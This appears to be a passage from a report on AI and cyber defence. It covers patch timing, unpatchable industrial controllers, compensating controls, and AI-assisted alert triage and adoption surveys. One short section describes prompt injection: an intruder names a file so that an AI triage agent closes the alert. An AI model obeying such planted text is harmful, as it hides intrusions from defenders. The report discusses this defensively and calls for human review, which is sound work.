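| Emergency, with a control that blocks 90% of attacks | $40,000 | $24,000 | $18,000 | $17,000 | $18,500 |

The hospital should test an ordinary patch for four days and install an emergency patch immediately, even though the patch may fail. Treating every patch as an emergency would nearly quadruple the cost of the ordinary ones, so ranking flaws matters for outages as well as break-ins.

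If AI made testing four times faster and changed nothing else, the hospital could do a day's testing in six hours, and the expected cost of an emergency would fall from $40,000 to $30,000. If AI also made attackers four times faster, the hospital would face the same risk in six hours as it previously faced in a day, and the expected cost would return to $40,000. But with more emergencies each year, the annual total would rise, which matches the queue model's result when everything speeds up together.

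In this example, blocking most attacks helps more than faster testing. It lowers the expected cost to $17,000 and gives staff three days to test. The 90% figure is optimistic for some flaws because Cloudflare's rules cover known forms of the attack, and an attacker may find another.

### Staged rollout, automatic rollback and AI-assisted testing

In a *staged rollout*, an owner patches a few machines and watches them before patching the rest. Suppose the hospital in the emergency above patches five of its 100 machines and waits two hours. The delay adds about $3,000 of break-in risk on the other 95. If the first five machines reveal half of the bad patches, the hospital saves about $19,000 in expected outage costs. Short stages are therefore worthwhile even in an emergency, if faults appear quickly.

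The November outages suggest two ways a trial group can fail. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for about four months until the traffic changed, so no reasonable trial period would have caught it. If the FAA's early account is right, traffic from one or two sites destabilised a national network. A trial group limits the damage only if its machines can't disrupt the others.

*Automatic rollback* restores the previous version when monitoring detects a problem. This is usually safe for an ordinary upgrade, but undoing a security patch brings the vulnerability back when attackers may already know about it. An owner who rolls back therefore needs a compensating control ready. Rollback also works poorly when a patch stops a machine from starting, because the machine can't repair itself.

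AI can help with *testing* by writing more tests and running them sooner. The benchmarks suggest it shouldn't be relied on alone, since many AI-written patches passed the usual automatic checks and were still wrong. The PHP case offers a little support for a narrower use, in which AI reproduces the attack and people decide what to change. Reproducing the attack could also help owners confirm that a fix has worked, which many teams struggled to do after PHP2Shell. Calif's harmless Java test checks this more directly than reading a version number, because it tries to trigger the flaw.

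These cases don't show how many outages any of the three remedies prevented. None of the remedies would have helped much during the two years when PHP's developers knew of a weakness but couldn't agree on a fix. The Foundation has called that a "structural failure" of decision-making and resources. It is changing its rules so that a majority vote can settle such disputes.

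## Industrial and old systems that cannot be patched

Owners of PHP servers could install a patch within a day of the first public exploit, but many machines in factories, waterworks and hospitals get patches months late or never. These machines are often *operational technology* (OT), the computers that control physical processes. A common type is the *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors.

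An AI that writes a fix in minutes helps the owner of an industrial or old system only if the owner can install it. Four obstacles can prevent that, and a single device may face all of them.

### Why a known flaw stays open

The manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines an *end-of-support* device as one whose manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or issues fixes. The owner can rarely fix the device themselves, because only the manufacturer has the source code, if anyone still does, and many newer devices accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature.

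AI may increase the number of unsupported devices. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, expects a "glut of unsupported software and firmware" (firmware is the software built into a device). He reasons that few companies can afford to upgrade everything at once, so many will secure their current and future versions and stop supporting older ones.

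Even if a fix exists, the device may be unable to receive it over a network, so an engineer may have to visit with a cable and the manufacturer's own tool. If a water company has 400 pumping stations and its engineer can update four a day, one patch would take 100 working days.

Certification is another obstacle. According to *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026), regulators or manufacturers often certify OT to run only with a defined set of software, which the owner can't easily change. For example, a chemical plant might have a controller that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. If assessors approved one version of its software, a patched version may need a new assessment, because a mistake in the patch could stop the shutdown from working.

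Finally, installing a patch can require the plant to stop, because a controller that runs a turbine or a furnace usually can't restart while the equipment is working. Many plants schedule their stops long in advance, so a patch that arrives in February may have to wait until September.

A device stays unpatched until every obstacle to patching it is removed. Even if AI wrote a perfect fix for a controller its manufacturer no longer supports, the owner would still need a way to load it, permission to run it and a time to install it.

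In 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that spread by itself, disrupted hospitals across the UK's National Health Service. Lee writes that a significant minority of NHS systems still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that this contributed to the problem.

### How much equipment is affected

Published figures cover parts of the problem, not the total number of machines that owners can't patch. Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection for such machines.

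*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. A fifth of them worked in energy. The industrial-security company Dragos was one of the sponsors, according to its *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025). SANS also ran a 2026 survey on AI threats to industrial systems. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports the results but not the sample size or sponsor, and quotes an executive of OPSWAT, which sells products for checking removable media.

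Dragos' *Launched* (2026) summarises the company's yearly review, which is based on its own monitoring, investigations and customer assessments. In its *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks counted devices visible to anyone on the internet.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Respondents who said old, incompatible systems held back secure remote access | 46% |
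| SANS 2026 survey, in Help Net Security | Respondents who named internet-reachable devices as a way in for attackers | 44%, up from 33% in 2025 |
| Dragos | 2025 advisories that offered neither a patch nor another protective measure | 25% |
| Dragos | Assessments that found poor separation between office and industrial networks | 81% |
| Palo Alto Networks | OT-related devices visible on the public internet | Nearly 20 million |

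An advisory is a public notice about flaws in a product, so the 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of machines have no patch. An advisory may cover a widely used waterworks controller or a model that few people bought. Dragos's press release gives 26%, a difference too small to matter here.

The 81% comes from organisations that hired Dragos, and their networks may be weaker or stronger than those of other organisations. The survey respondents are mostly security professionals, so small utilities that employ none are probably underrepresented.

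Palo Alto's count is very broad. The company also reports a 332% rise in exposed devices and services, but this could include devices that earlier scans missed. An exposed device isn't necessarily impossible to patch, either. The count matters because an unpatched device loses its simplest protection when outsiders can reach it over the public internet.

Network equipment that vendors no longer support is hard to count because owners don't always know what they have. In February 2026 CISA gave US federal civilian agencies three months just to list their unsupported *edge devices*, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network.

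### A controller that stops once a year

Christopher notes that many industrial systems have life cycles measured in decades. An example with invented numbers shows how much such a system would benefit from faster fixes. A plant uses one controller for 20 years and can update it only during a yearly maintenance stop. When somebody publishes a flaw, the manufacturer takes 60 days to write and test a fix, or 6 days with AI.

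Flaws become public at any time of year, so a finished fix waits an average of half a year, or about 183 days, for the plant's next stop. Defence time is therefore about 243 days without AI and 189 days with it. On average, the plant gains all 54 days that AI saved the manufacturer.

But the effect behind that average is very uneven. AI makes a difference only if a stop falls within the 54 days that AI saved, which happens for about 15% of flaws. The plant repairs those a year earlier and the other 85% on the same day as it would have without AI.

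According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit was 24 days in 2025. Without AI, the plant never installs a fix within 24 days, because the manufacturer takes 60 days to write one. With AI, the manufacturer takes 6 days, and the plant installs the fix in time for about 5% of flaws, those disclosed between 6 and 24 days before a stop. Even if the manufacturer wrote every fix instantly, this share would rise only to about 7%.

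Some attackers quickly turn public exploits into attacks. Dragos describes a group it calls AZURITE, which targets the computers that engineers use to program controllers. The group uses published demonstration code before owners install patches.

A second maintenance stop each year would reduce defence time from 243 days to about 151, a larger reduction than an instant fix would achieve with one stop. Plants have only one stop a year because each one reduces production, so adding another may be far more expensive than better software.

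The controller's 20-year life matters even more. Suppose one serious flaw becomes public each year, and the manufacturer supports it for only the first 12 years. The table shows total exposure in flaw-years, where one flaw-year is one known flaw left unpatched for a year.

| What changes | Exposure from flaws published in years 1–12 | Exposure from flaws published in years 13–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
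| Nothing | 8.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| AI cuts fix-writing from 60 days to 6 | 6.2 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| Two stops a year | 5.0 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Support lasts all 20 years | 8.0 | 5.1 | 13.1 |
| Support lasts all 20 years, and AI cuts fix-writing | 6.2 | 4.1 | 10.3 |

Most of the exposure comes from the eight flaws published after support ends, which stay open for an average of four years, until the plant scraps the controller. Writing fixes faster reduces total exposure by less than 5%, while extending support to the controller's whole life reduces it by two-thirds.

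If AI made fixes cheap enough, manufacturers might support old products for much longer, which may be a better argument for AI than speed. Simonovich expects the opposite, because AI also increases the number of flaws manufacturers must deal with. Which effect is larger depends on what customers demand and what manufacturers can charge for. If AI doubled the number of published flaws and support still ended after 12 years, exposure would rise to about 76 flaw-years, even with the faster fixes.

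### Protection without a patch

An owner who can't patch has to rely on compensating controls, or replace the device.

| Measure | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Attackers elsewhere from reaching the device | A forgotten connection, a stolen password or an infected USB drive gets round it |
| Filtering at the boundary | Known attacks that cross the filter | The attack is new, consists of normal commands or starts behind the filter |
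| Monitoring | Nothing directly, but it lets staff intervene | The device can't report, nobody is watching or the attack looks normal |
| Replacement | Attacks on the old device's flaws | It takes too long, or the owner doesn't know the device exists |

*Isolation* suits industrial equipment because a controller typically exchanges data with only a few machines. Lee recommends dividing the network so finely that only those machines can connect to the controller. An attacker who breaks into an office computer then can't send anything directly to the controller, even if the controller has a flaw.

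He also warns that isolation rarely lasts. A system with an *air gap* has no connection to any other network, but staff and contractors add links to move data or make a quick repair, and links meant to be temporary tend to stay. Even hardware that lets data flow only outwards may fail to protect a plant if somebody finds it inconvenient and bypasses it.

Dragos reports that 73% of all the incidents it has investigated involved stolen credentials for a remote-access system or for the computer through which staff enter the industrial network, so attackers could use entrances built for the plant's own staff. Christopher found that 31% of respondents had no formal central list of such entrances, and without one a company may not know about all the entrances it needs to close.

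Other attacks arrive on devices that people carry in. In the 2026 SANS survey, 24% of respondents named infected removable media as a way in, up from 15%. This category includes the USB drives and laptops that carry patches into isolated plants, so updating an isolated machine can expose it. Isolation can still help. If it kept out nine attackers in ten throughout the controller's life, it would reduce the risk from 40 flaw-years to the equivalent of 4, a larger reduction than any in the earlier table. Faghani's simulation was less encouraging about isolation, though the simulated company never cleaned its compromised machines.

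*Filtering* means inspecting traffic before it reaches the device and blocking anything that matches a known attack. Security companies call this "virtual patching" because it can protect a machine that nobody can patch. Lee works for Cisco, which sells the firewalls he recommends, and his article gives no measurements of how many attacks they block.

A recent campaign shows a weakness in this approach. Five US agencies warned in NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in US energy, water, food and manufacturing sites. The targets ranged from the old S7-200 line to the current S7-1500. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory through the same protocol engineers use, and the attackers disguised them as monitoring tools.

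According to 1898 & Co.'s *Active threat targeting Siemens S7 series programmable logic controllers*, the warning did not concern a new flaw. A filter that looks only for exploits will not detect an attacker who sends valid commands to a controller with a default password. The agencies therefore advise owners to block the protocol completely at the outer firewall, let only approved engineering computers use it, and investigate any change made outside a maintenance period.

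Attackers can also target the filter, as they did with security gateways and firewalls in the PHP attacks. If the manufacturer no longer supports the firewall, it becomes another unpatched machine, and it is exposed to the internet.

*Monitoring* also benefits from the predictability that makes isolation practical. If a pump controller has received commands from the same two computers for ten years, a command from a third is worth a phone call to check. But Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46% of its assessments.

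Edge devices are particularly hard to monitor because they often run operating systems that ordinary security tools don't support, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that attackers hid on such devices for nearly 400 days in some cases, and that often survived restarts and clean-up attempts. Many companies keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder they could no longer see how the break-in had happened.

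*Replacement* is the only one of the four measures that removes the old flaws. CISA's directive of February 2026 gives federal agencies one year to remove devices that were already past support and 18 months to remove all the devices they identify, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. Agencies must install supported updates immediately where these exist, although Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* notes an exception for updates that would hinder essential functions.

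Even when a government has identified the devices, knows that hostile states exploit them and can order its own agencies to act, it still gives them a year. Routers are also easier to replace than industrial controllers. A new controller may need new wiring to dozens of sensors, a rewritten program and another safety assessment, all during the yearly shutdown.

### What AI can do for old equipment

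AI might help with the obstacles to patching as well as write fixes faster. It could analyse software whose source code nobody has, translate old programs into modern languages, find devices that owners have forgotten, or design filter rules. The evidence for these uses is uneven, and the most detailed tests come from the attacking side.

The best test of AI on old device software comes from the security company Forescout. In 2026, its researchers used Claude to adapt a working exploit for one model of WAGO programmable logic controller to a similar model. They had the second controller's firmware but not its source code. Claude identified the system and its hardware, helped locate the known flaw, and eventually produced a working attack. It also pointed to what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw.

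The researchers had to steer the AI away from dead ends and supply information it couldn't work out. The last stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI use. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, the AI wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled the device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI.

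For defenders, this is modest evidence that AI can help find weaknesses in closed software, which would help an owner decide what to filter or isolate first. It doesn't show that AI can repair such software, since nobody tried. Repair is also riskier. Forescout lost a test unit, but a plant that loads a faulty fix could lose a working controller that the manufacturer no longer sells.

Translating old code is also difficult because the new program must do everything the old one does, including undocumented behaviour. AI-written patches, which change only a few lines, often failed the stricter checks in Shen and colleagues' benchmark of hard flaws, and a translation changes every line. Because a translated controller program is new software, the owner must certify, load and test it during a shutdown. Translation could end a plant's dependence on a supplier that is no longer available, but it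 would not shorten the wait for installation.

The strongest case for AI is in finding forgotten devices, and the evidence comes from a break-in. In January 2026 an attacker got into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico and used Claude to explore it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment, recognised what it was without any briefing on industrial systems, and marked it as an important target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the attacker gaining access, much faster than is typical by hand.

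A defender could give the same model the same job, along with passwords, network diagrams and staff who can answer questions. This would produce a list of devices without repairing any of them, but every compensating control starts from such a list. The job also avoids two of the obstacles, because examining recorded network traffic requires no certificate and no shutdown. However, the Monterrey case doesn't show how many devices the AI missed, which matters more to a defender, who needs a complete list, than it did to the attacker, who needed only one good target.

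AI also looks promising for drafting filter rules. Industrial traffic is so regular that an AI could study several months of it and propose a list of permitted connections. But rules based on recent traffic might block rare messages, such as an emergency shutdown command last sent three years ago, so an engineer who knows the plant would have to check the rules. Respondents to the 2026 SANS survey named a shortage of AI skills and doubts about trusting the technology as the biggest limits on using AI in their own defence.

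Old equipment can also become less protected when it is connected to AI. In the same survey, 37% of organisations had deployed or were testing AI to automate or optimise industrial processes. Of the AI systems in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to the control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and another 26% of respondents didn't know whether theirs could. A plant that connects an isolated controller to an AI service to save fuel gives attackers a new path to that controller. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, and requiring a person to approve any change that affects safety.

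### Are these systems protected already?

Many industrial specialists think the alarm about unpatched flaws is exaggerated, because most of the equipment is protected by other defences and attacking it takes rare skills. On this view, the lead-time gap is already closed for many old machines, whatever AI attackers and defenders have.

The industrial-security company EmberOT examined 2,203 industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025 that were rated high or critical, and found confirmed real-world exploits for only 29 of them, or 1.32% (*ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation*, 2026). Dragos similarly judged that only about 3% of industrial flaws needed immediate action, that 71% could wait for the next maintenance stop or for compensating controls, and that the other 27% needed no repair.

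The 1.32% of industrial flaws counted as exploited is similar to VulnCheck's share for recorded flaws of all kinds. The two counts use different evidence, but they don't suggest that industrial flaws are much safer than others. Poor monitoring may also hide some industrial attacks, and a count of exploited flaws leaves out campaigns that can succeed with a default password, like the one against Siemens controllers.

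Dragos' 71% also depends on conditions that many owners don't meet. A flaw can wait for the yearly shutdown if the device is otherwise protected from attackers until then. The same flaw is much more urgent where the office network leads straight to the controllers, as assessors found in many of the 81% with poor separation.

Isolation narrowly protected the utility near Monterrey. Claude tried many likely passwords on the server it had found, and all of them failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial network. This is encouraging for owners who can't patch, because a good enough password on an ordinary login page stopped an attacker with a capable model. But that password was the only barrier between the office network and important equipment.

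The need for specialist knowledge is becoming a weaker protection for industrial systems. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites experts who say that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) have often discouraged hackers, and that AI is changing this for both attackers and defenders. Five US agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write working scripts against controllers. However, they describe reconnaissance and preparation, not damage caused by the scripts.

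Dragos draws a narrower conclusion from Monterrey, where the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and relied on the AI for it. Dragos says current models add no new industrial attack methods but make industrial equipment easier to notice for anyone already inside the office network. Forescout's experiment supports this, since the AI recognised a device quickly but still needed an expert's help to write a low-level attack on one. Attackers may skip low-level attacks while easier routes exist. Forescout notes that recent attacks on exposed PLCs disrupted US water facilities without sophisticated exploits.

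Some groups learned to attack old industrial equipment without needing AI, so the difficulty of acquiring those skills did not stop them. Dragos tracks two related groups, KAMACITE and ELECTRUM, that it holds responsible for the power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Between March and July 2025, KAMACITE studied industrial devices in the United States, including the screens, motor drives and meters that together control a process. In December 2025, ELECTRUM attacked wind and solar installations in Poland.

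Criminals can also stop a plant without understanding its industrial equipment. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups a year earlier. Many of them attack the ordinary Windows servers that run control software, or the systems that host those servers. Engineers then can't see or control the process, and the plant may have to shut down even though its pumps, valves and controllers still work.

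## AI in detecting and stopping intrusions, and who has adopted it

Staff who notice ransomware on a factory's Windows servers in time can stop the attack without patching anything. Detection can also catch an attacker who uses a stolen password or a zero-day, so it is the strongest example for the claim that equal access to AI protects defenders.

Large organisations do this work in a *security operations centre* (SOC), where analysts watch for signs of a break-in. Their software raises *alerts*, such as a warning that somebody has logged in from an unusual country. An intruder needs time to get from the first machine to the real target, and defenders succeed if they find and remove the intruder before serious damage occurs.

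| Step | What AI can do | What usually waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Sort alerts | Collect evidence from logs and mark each alert as harmless or suspicious | Checking the suspicious ones |
| Spot unusual behaviour | Compare what each user and machine does with what they normally do | Deciding whether there is an innocent explanation |
| Contain the intrusion | Disconnect a machine or lock an account | Permission to interrupt somebody's work |
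| Investigate and recover | Draft a summary of what happened | Confirming that the intruder has gone, and restoring systems |

### Sorting alerts

The first stage of handling alerts is *triage*, in which an analyst closes each alert or passes it on for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority of alerts don't correspond to real threats. According to *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), overwhelmed analysts often have time to investigate only a few alerts. An AI agent can look at every alert, search the logs for what the user or program did before and after it, and give a verdict.

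*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two sets of alerts. The first set had 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms. GPT-5 caught 48 of the attacks and cleared all the false alarms, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all the attacks and cleared 46 of the false alarms. On the second set, Claude caught four of five attacks and cleared 27 of 30 false alarms.

Even with these scores, most of the alerts an AI passes on in a SOC would be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them are real. If an AI wrongly passes on 8% of the false alarms, as Claude did on the first set, analysts receive about 800 false alarms along with the ten real ones. At five minutes per alert, they need about 67 hours a day to check them. Without AI, checking everything would take 833 hours, which no company would pay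 for. So the AI saves most of the work, even though about 99% of the alerts it passes on are false.

GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but with only 50 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms a day. The tests were also easier than real work because they gave the AI a selected recording of network traffic, whereas an analyst has to search for the evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a more realistic test, in which the AI starts from a single alert and has to search a working security log system.

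*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) argues that language models are too slow for real-time work because they take three to five seconds per alert. But at four seconds each, one copy of a model would get through 10,000 alerts in about 11 hours, and a company can run several copies. A bigger concern is *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in text that the AI will read. For example, an intruder might give a file a name that causes the AI to close the alert. The paper therefore calls for human review and a record of how the AI reached each decision.

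### Spotting unusual behaviour

Older detection tools look for known signs of an attack, such as the address of a server that criminals have used before. Attackers change these signs quickly, and Kutscher recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead. For example, a hospital clerk might normally open 40 patient files a day from one computer. If the clerk's account opens 4,000 files at 3 a.m. from a new address, software that has learned the normal pattern can raise an alert, even if the attacker has the right password and used no known flaw.

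The method works less well against intruders who behave like staff. Help Net Security reports that some groups use only the tools already present on the victim's network, imitate administrators and remove traces of their activity. North Korean IT workers who get jobs under false identities are an extreme case, because their activity is part of the normal pattern from their first day and there may be no change to notice. In Mandiant's investigations, these workers typically went undetected for 122 days, as did spies.

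### How long intruders stay, and how fast they hand over access

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder spends inside a network before somebody detects them. According to Kutscher, the median in Mandiant's cases rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Yet organisations found the intruder themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Help Net Security adds that they took about nine days in those cases. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before.

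A longer dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that detection got worse. Suppose investigators find five intruders who had been inside for 3, 6, 11, 20 and 40 days, a median of 11. If a better tool also finds two spies who had been hiding for 200 and 300 days, the median rises to 20, even though defenders are better off. Mandiant itself attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defences, and long-running espionage and North Korean cases account for much of it.

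The figure is also weak evidence about AI, because Mandiant doesn't separate organisations that use AI from those that don't. If an AI helps staff remove an intruder within an hour, the company probably never calls in investigators, so the success doesn't appear in the data.

The other widely quoted figure is the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing the access to a second group, which might install ransomware. It fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which doesn't require AI, instead of finding a buyer afterwards.

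No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, but defenders usually have longer than that. In one 2025 case, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection. Help Net Security also reports that two groups split the work this way in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, though that was up from 4% in 2022.

Faster handovers change which alerts matter. Criminals often get their first foothold with simple malware that looks like a routine nuisance, and Kutscher advises treating alerts about it as signs of a more serious attack to come. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of the ransomware cases in 2025, double the share in 2024. An AI that closes minor alerts to save analysts time could therefore close one that would have let them stop a ransomware attack.

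### Letting software disconnect machines

In that 70-minute case, an AI that judged the first alert in a few seconds and then disconnected the infected computer would have had plenty of time. If the alert had arrived at 2 a.m., an analyst who started work at 8 would have seen it nearly five hours too late. In the actual attack, the second group destroyed backups and installed ransomware.

Automatic containment needs a much lower error rate than sorting alerts does. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, an 8% error rate would disconnect about 800 uncompromised machines daily. To disconnect at most one a day, the AI could be wrong about only one harmless alert in 10,000. Showing that it was this reliable would take about 30,000 test cases without a mistake, and the benchmark above used 80.

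An owner can make this easier by approving automatic action only where a mistake would do little harm and the evidence is strong. A hospital might let software disconnect an office laptop that starts locking files, but require a call to the ward before it disconnects a computer that nurses use to check medicines. Stopping an attack on the machines where a mistake would do the most harm would still depend on someone answering the phone at night.

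### Studies of analysts working with AI

The most informative controlled study comes from Microsoft, which tested its own AI agent for sorting emails that employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups and had each analyst judge 25 emails. One group had no AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third got the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

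Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails in the study, but only 11 of those were malicious. Microsoft's larger internal samples suggest the agent catches about 80% of malicious emails, and that about 80% of the emails it flags are malicious. When Bono imitated these errors by giving analysts some false verdicts, the figure fell to 5 times, or 3.1 times if malicious emails were more common.

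Around four-fifths of the gain came from analysts not reading emails that the agent had cleared, but this means nobody catches the malicious emails it misses. If the agent flags 80 of 100 malicious emails, the other 20 go through unread. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged, so they would stop about 70 of the 100, compared with 79 for analysts without AI.

Bono found no statistically significant difference between these results and concluded that the productivity gains did not weaken protection. But the trial was small enough to miss a real loss, and the observed difference was toward worse protection.

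He also argues that having analysts read the cleared emails has little benefit, because they tend to agree with the agent. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. But the analysts who saw the verdict still caught the other 54%, so having them read the cleared emails would raise the total caught from about 70 to 81. Each extra catch would require reading about 70 more emails, which would take about two hours. (The paper gives its reading times in seconds, but only minutes are plausible.) Spending two hours to stop one attack may be worthwhile for a company whose staff can move large sums of money.

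The trial covers email phishing, which attackers now use less. Kutscher reports that email phishing began only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 11% for phone calls that trick staff and 32% for exploits. He attributes the decline partly to better automated defences, which is evidence that detection can work at scale. But attackers moved to phone calls, which are harder for software to stop.

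Microsoft's earlier trials found smaller gains. In a trial with 147 security professionals, those given its Copilot assistant were 7% more accurate overall than those without it (Microsoft, 2024). The company's *The AI-powered CISO* also reports a 22% improvement in speed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, warns that a similar trial with 149 novices was an unblinded vendor evaluation that nobody has independently repeated. These trials used older models, so they may understate what current ones can do.

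Studies in working SOCs show more modest uses. The same review describes 45 analysts who sent GPT-4 a total of 3,090 queries over ten months. The most common purpose was to understand a computer command (31% of queries), while 22% of queries were about writing or editing text. Only some of the analysts kept using GPT-4.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes another study, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. When analysts wrote summaries with AI, the work took less effort and the summaries were easier to read. None of these studies measured whether analysts with AI found intruders sooner, which matters most for the lead-time gap.

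### How many organisations use AI for defence

Survey estimates of the share of organisations using AI for defence range from 3% to 83%, largely because the surveys differed in their questions and respondents. ISC2 (2025), an association of security professionals, asked whether teams had already integrated AI security tools. It posted the survey on its members' web pages, according to TechIntelPro's *ISC2 2025 AI Adoption Pulse Survey*, so members interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) counted organisations that had adopted AI for cybersecurity. The SANS Institute counted active use of AI in security strategy, according to FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*.

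Other counts are broader or narrower. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, reports that a survey by the professional association ISSA and the research firm Omdia included organisations that were only planning to adopt AI. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from Darktrace, which sells AI security products, counted collections of security tools that include generative AI. Spain's national statistics office, INE, surveyed companies of all kinds with ten or more employees for *Use of ICTs in companies*.

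| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INE, early 2024 | Spanish companies | Uses AI for computer security | About 3% |
| ISC2, May 2025 | 436 security professionals | Team has integrated AI security tools | 30% |
| World Economic Forum, published January 2026 | Chief executives, heads of security and others | Organisation has adopted AI for cybersecurity | 77% |
| Darktrace, 2026 | Security professionals | Security tools include generative AI | 77% |
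| SANS, 2026 | 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives | Active use in security strategy | 78%, up from 50% a year earlier |
| ISSA and Omdia, 2026 | Security professionals | Using AI or planning to | 83% |

The higher figures probably include many organisations that are still testing AI. Another 42% of ISC2's respondents were evaluating or trying out AI tools, which together with the 30% makes 72%, close to the World Economic Forum's figure. Only 27% of the practitioners in the SANS survey called their use of AI mature, and most said it was still in a supporting role or a pilot. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 67% were still experimenting with AI or exploring a strategy. So perhaps three in ten organisations with security staff rely on AI in their daily defence.

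The Spanish figure is the only one here from official statistics, and it includes companies with no security staff. INE found that 12.4% of companies used AI and that 23.2% of those used it for security, which gives about 3% of all companies. The same calculation gives about 21% of companies with 250 or more employees and 1.6% of those with fewer than 50. Overall AI use had risen to 21.1% by early 2025, according to INE, so the security figure has probably risen too. The security figure may also miss companies that don't know their security software contains AI. The World Economic Forum notes that AI often arrives as a feature in an update.

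AI use is less clearly related to organisation size in the ISC2 survey. The share of teams using AI was 37% in organisations with more than 10,000 employees and 20% in those with fewer than 100. But it was 33% in those with 100 to 499 employees and only 20% in those with 500 to 2,499. With 436 respondents split into five groups, some of this variation may be due to chance.

Differences between sectors were larger. Industrial companies led with 38%, while financial services had 21% and the public sector 16%. The low figure for finance is surprising, since banks have large security budgets. ISC2 doesn't explain it, but regulation may be part of the reason. The World Economic Forum's interviewees said that financial, regulatory or procedural barriers held back some industries. The Forum also found that small companies, governments and charities tended to lag behind large companies.

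Among the World Economic Forum's respondents, the most common use of AI was detecting phishing (52%), followed by responding to intrusions and anomalies (46%) and analysing user behaviour (40%). Among energy companies that used AI, 69% used it to respond to intrusions and anomalies.

### What holds defenders back

Lack of knowledge is the barrier organisations name most often. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 54% named insufficient knowledge or skills, 41% the need for human oversight, and 39% uncertainty about risk. PwC (2025) surveyed 3,887 business and technology executives in 72 countries. Half named a lack of knowledge about applying AI to cyber defence as a challenge, and 41% a lack of relevant skills, according to BizTechReports' *AI is now the leading cybersecurity investment priority* (2025). Spanish companies gave similar reasons for not using any AI: 79% lacked expertise,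 49% were unsure of the legal consequences, and 47% thought it cost too much.

EY reports that 85% of senior security leaders who use AI consider their security budget too small for AI-enabled threats. In Darktrace's survey, according to a Cloud Security Alliance article, insufficient budget ranks near the bottom of the reasons security chiefs give for struggling against such threats. Both findings can be true, since a leader can want a bigger budget and still think a shortage of knowledge is the more serious problem. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject, since EY sells advice and Darktrace sells AI.

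Trust has become a larger problem as use has grown. In the SANS survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats, up from 45% in 2025. Some of that rise is natural, because people who use a tool more see more of its mistakes. Two-thirds said AI had misled them at least once in the past year. SANS also warns that teams measure the time AI saves more often than the share of real threats it catches. A team could therefore think its AI was working well until a serious break-in.

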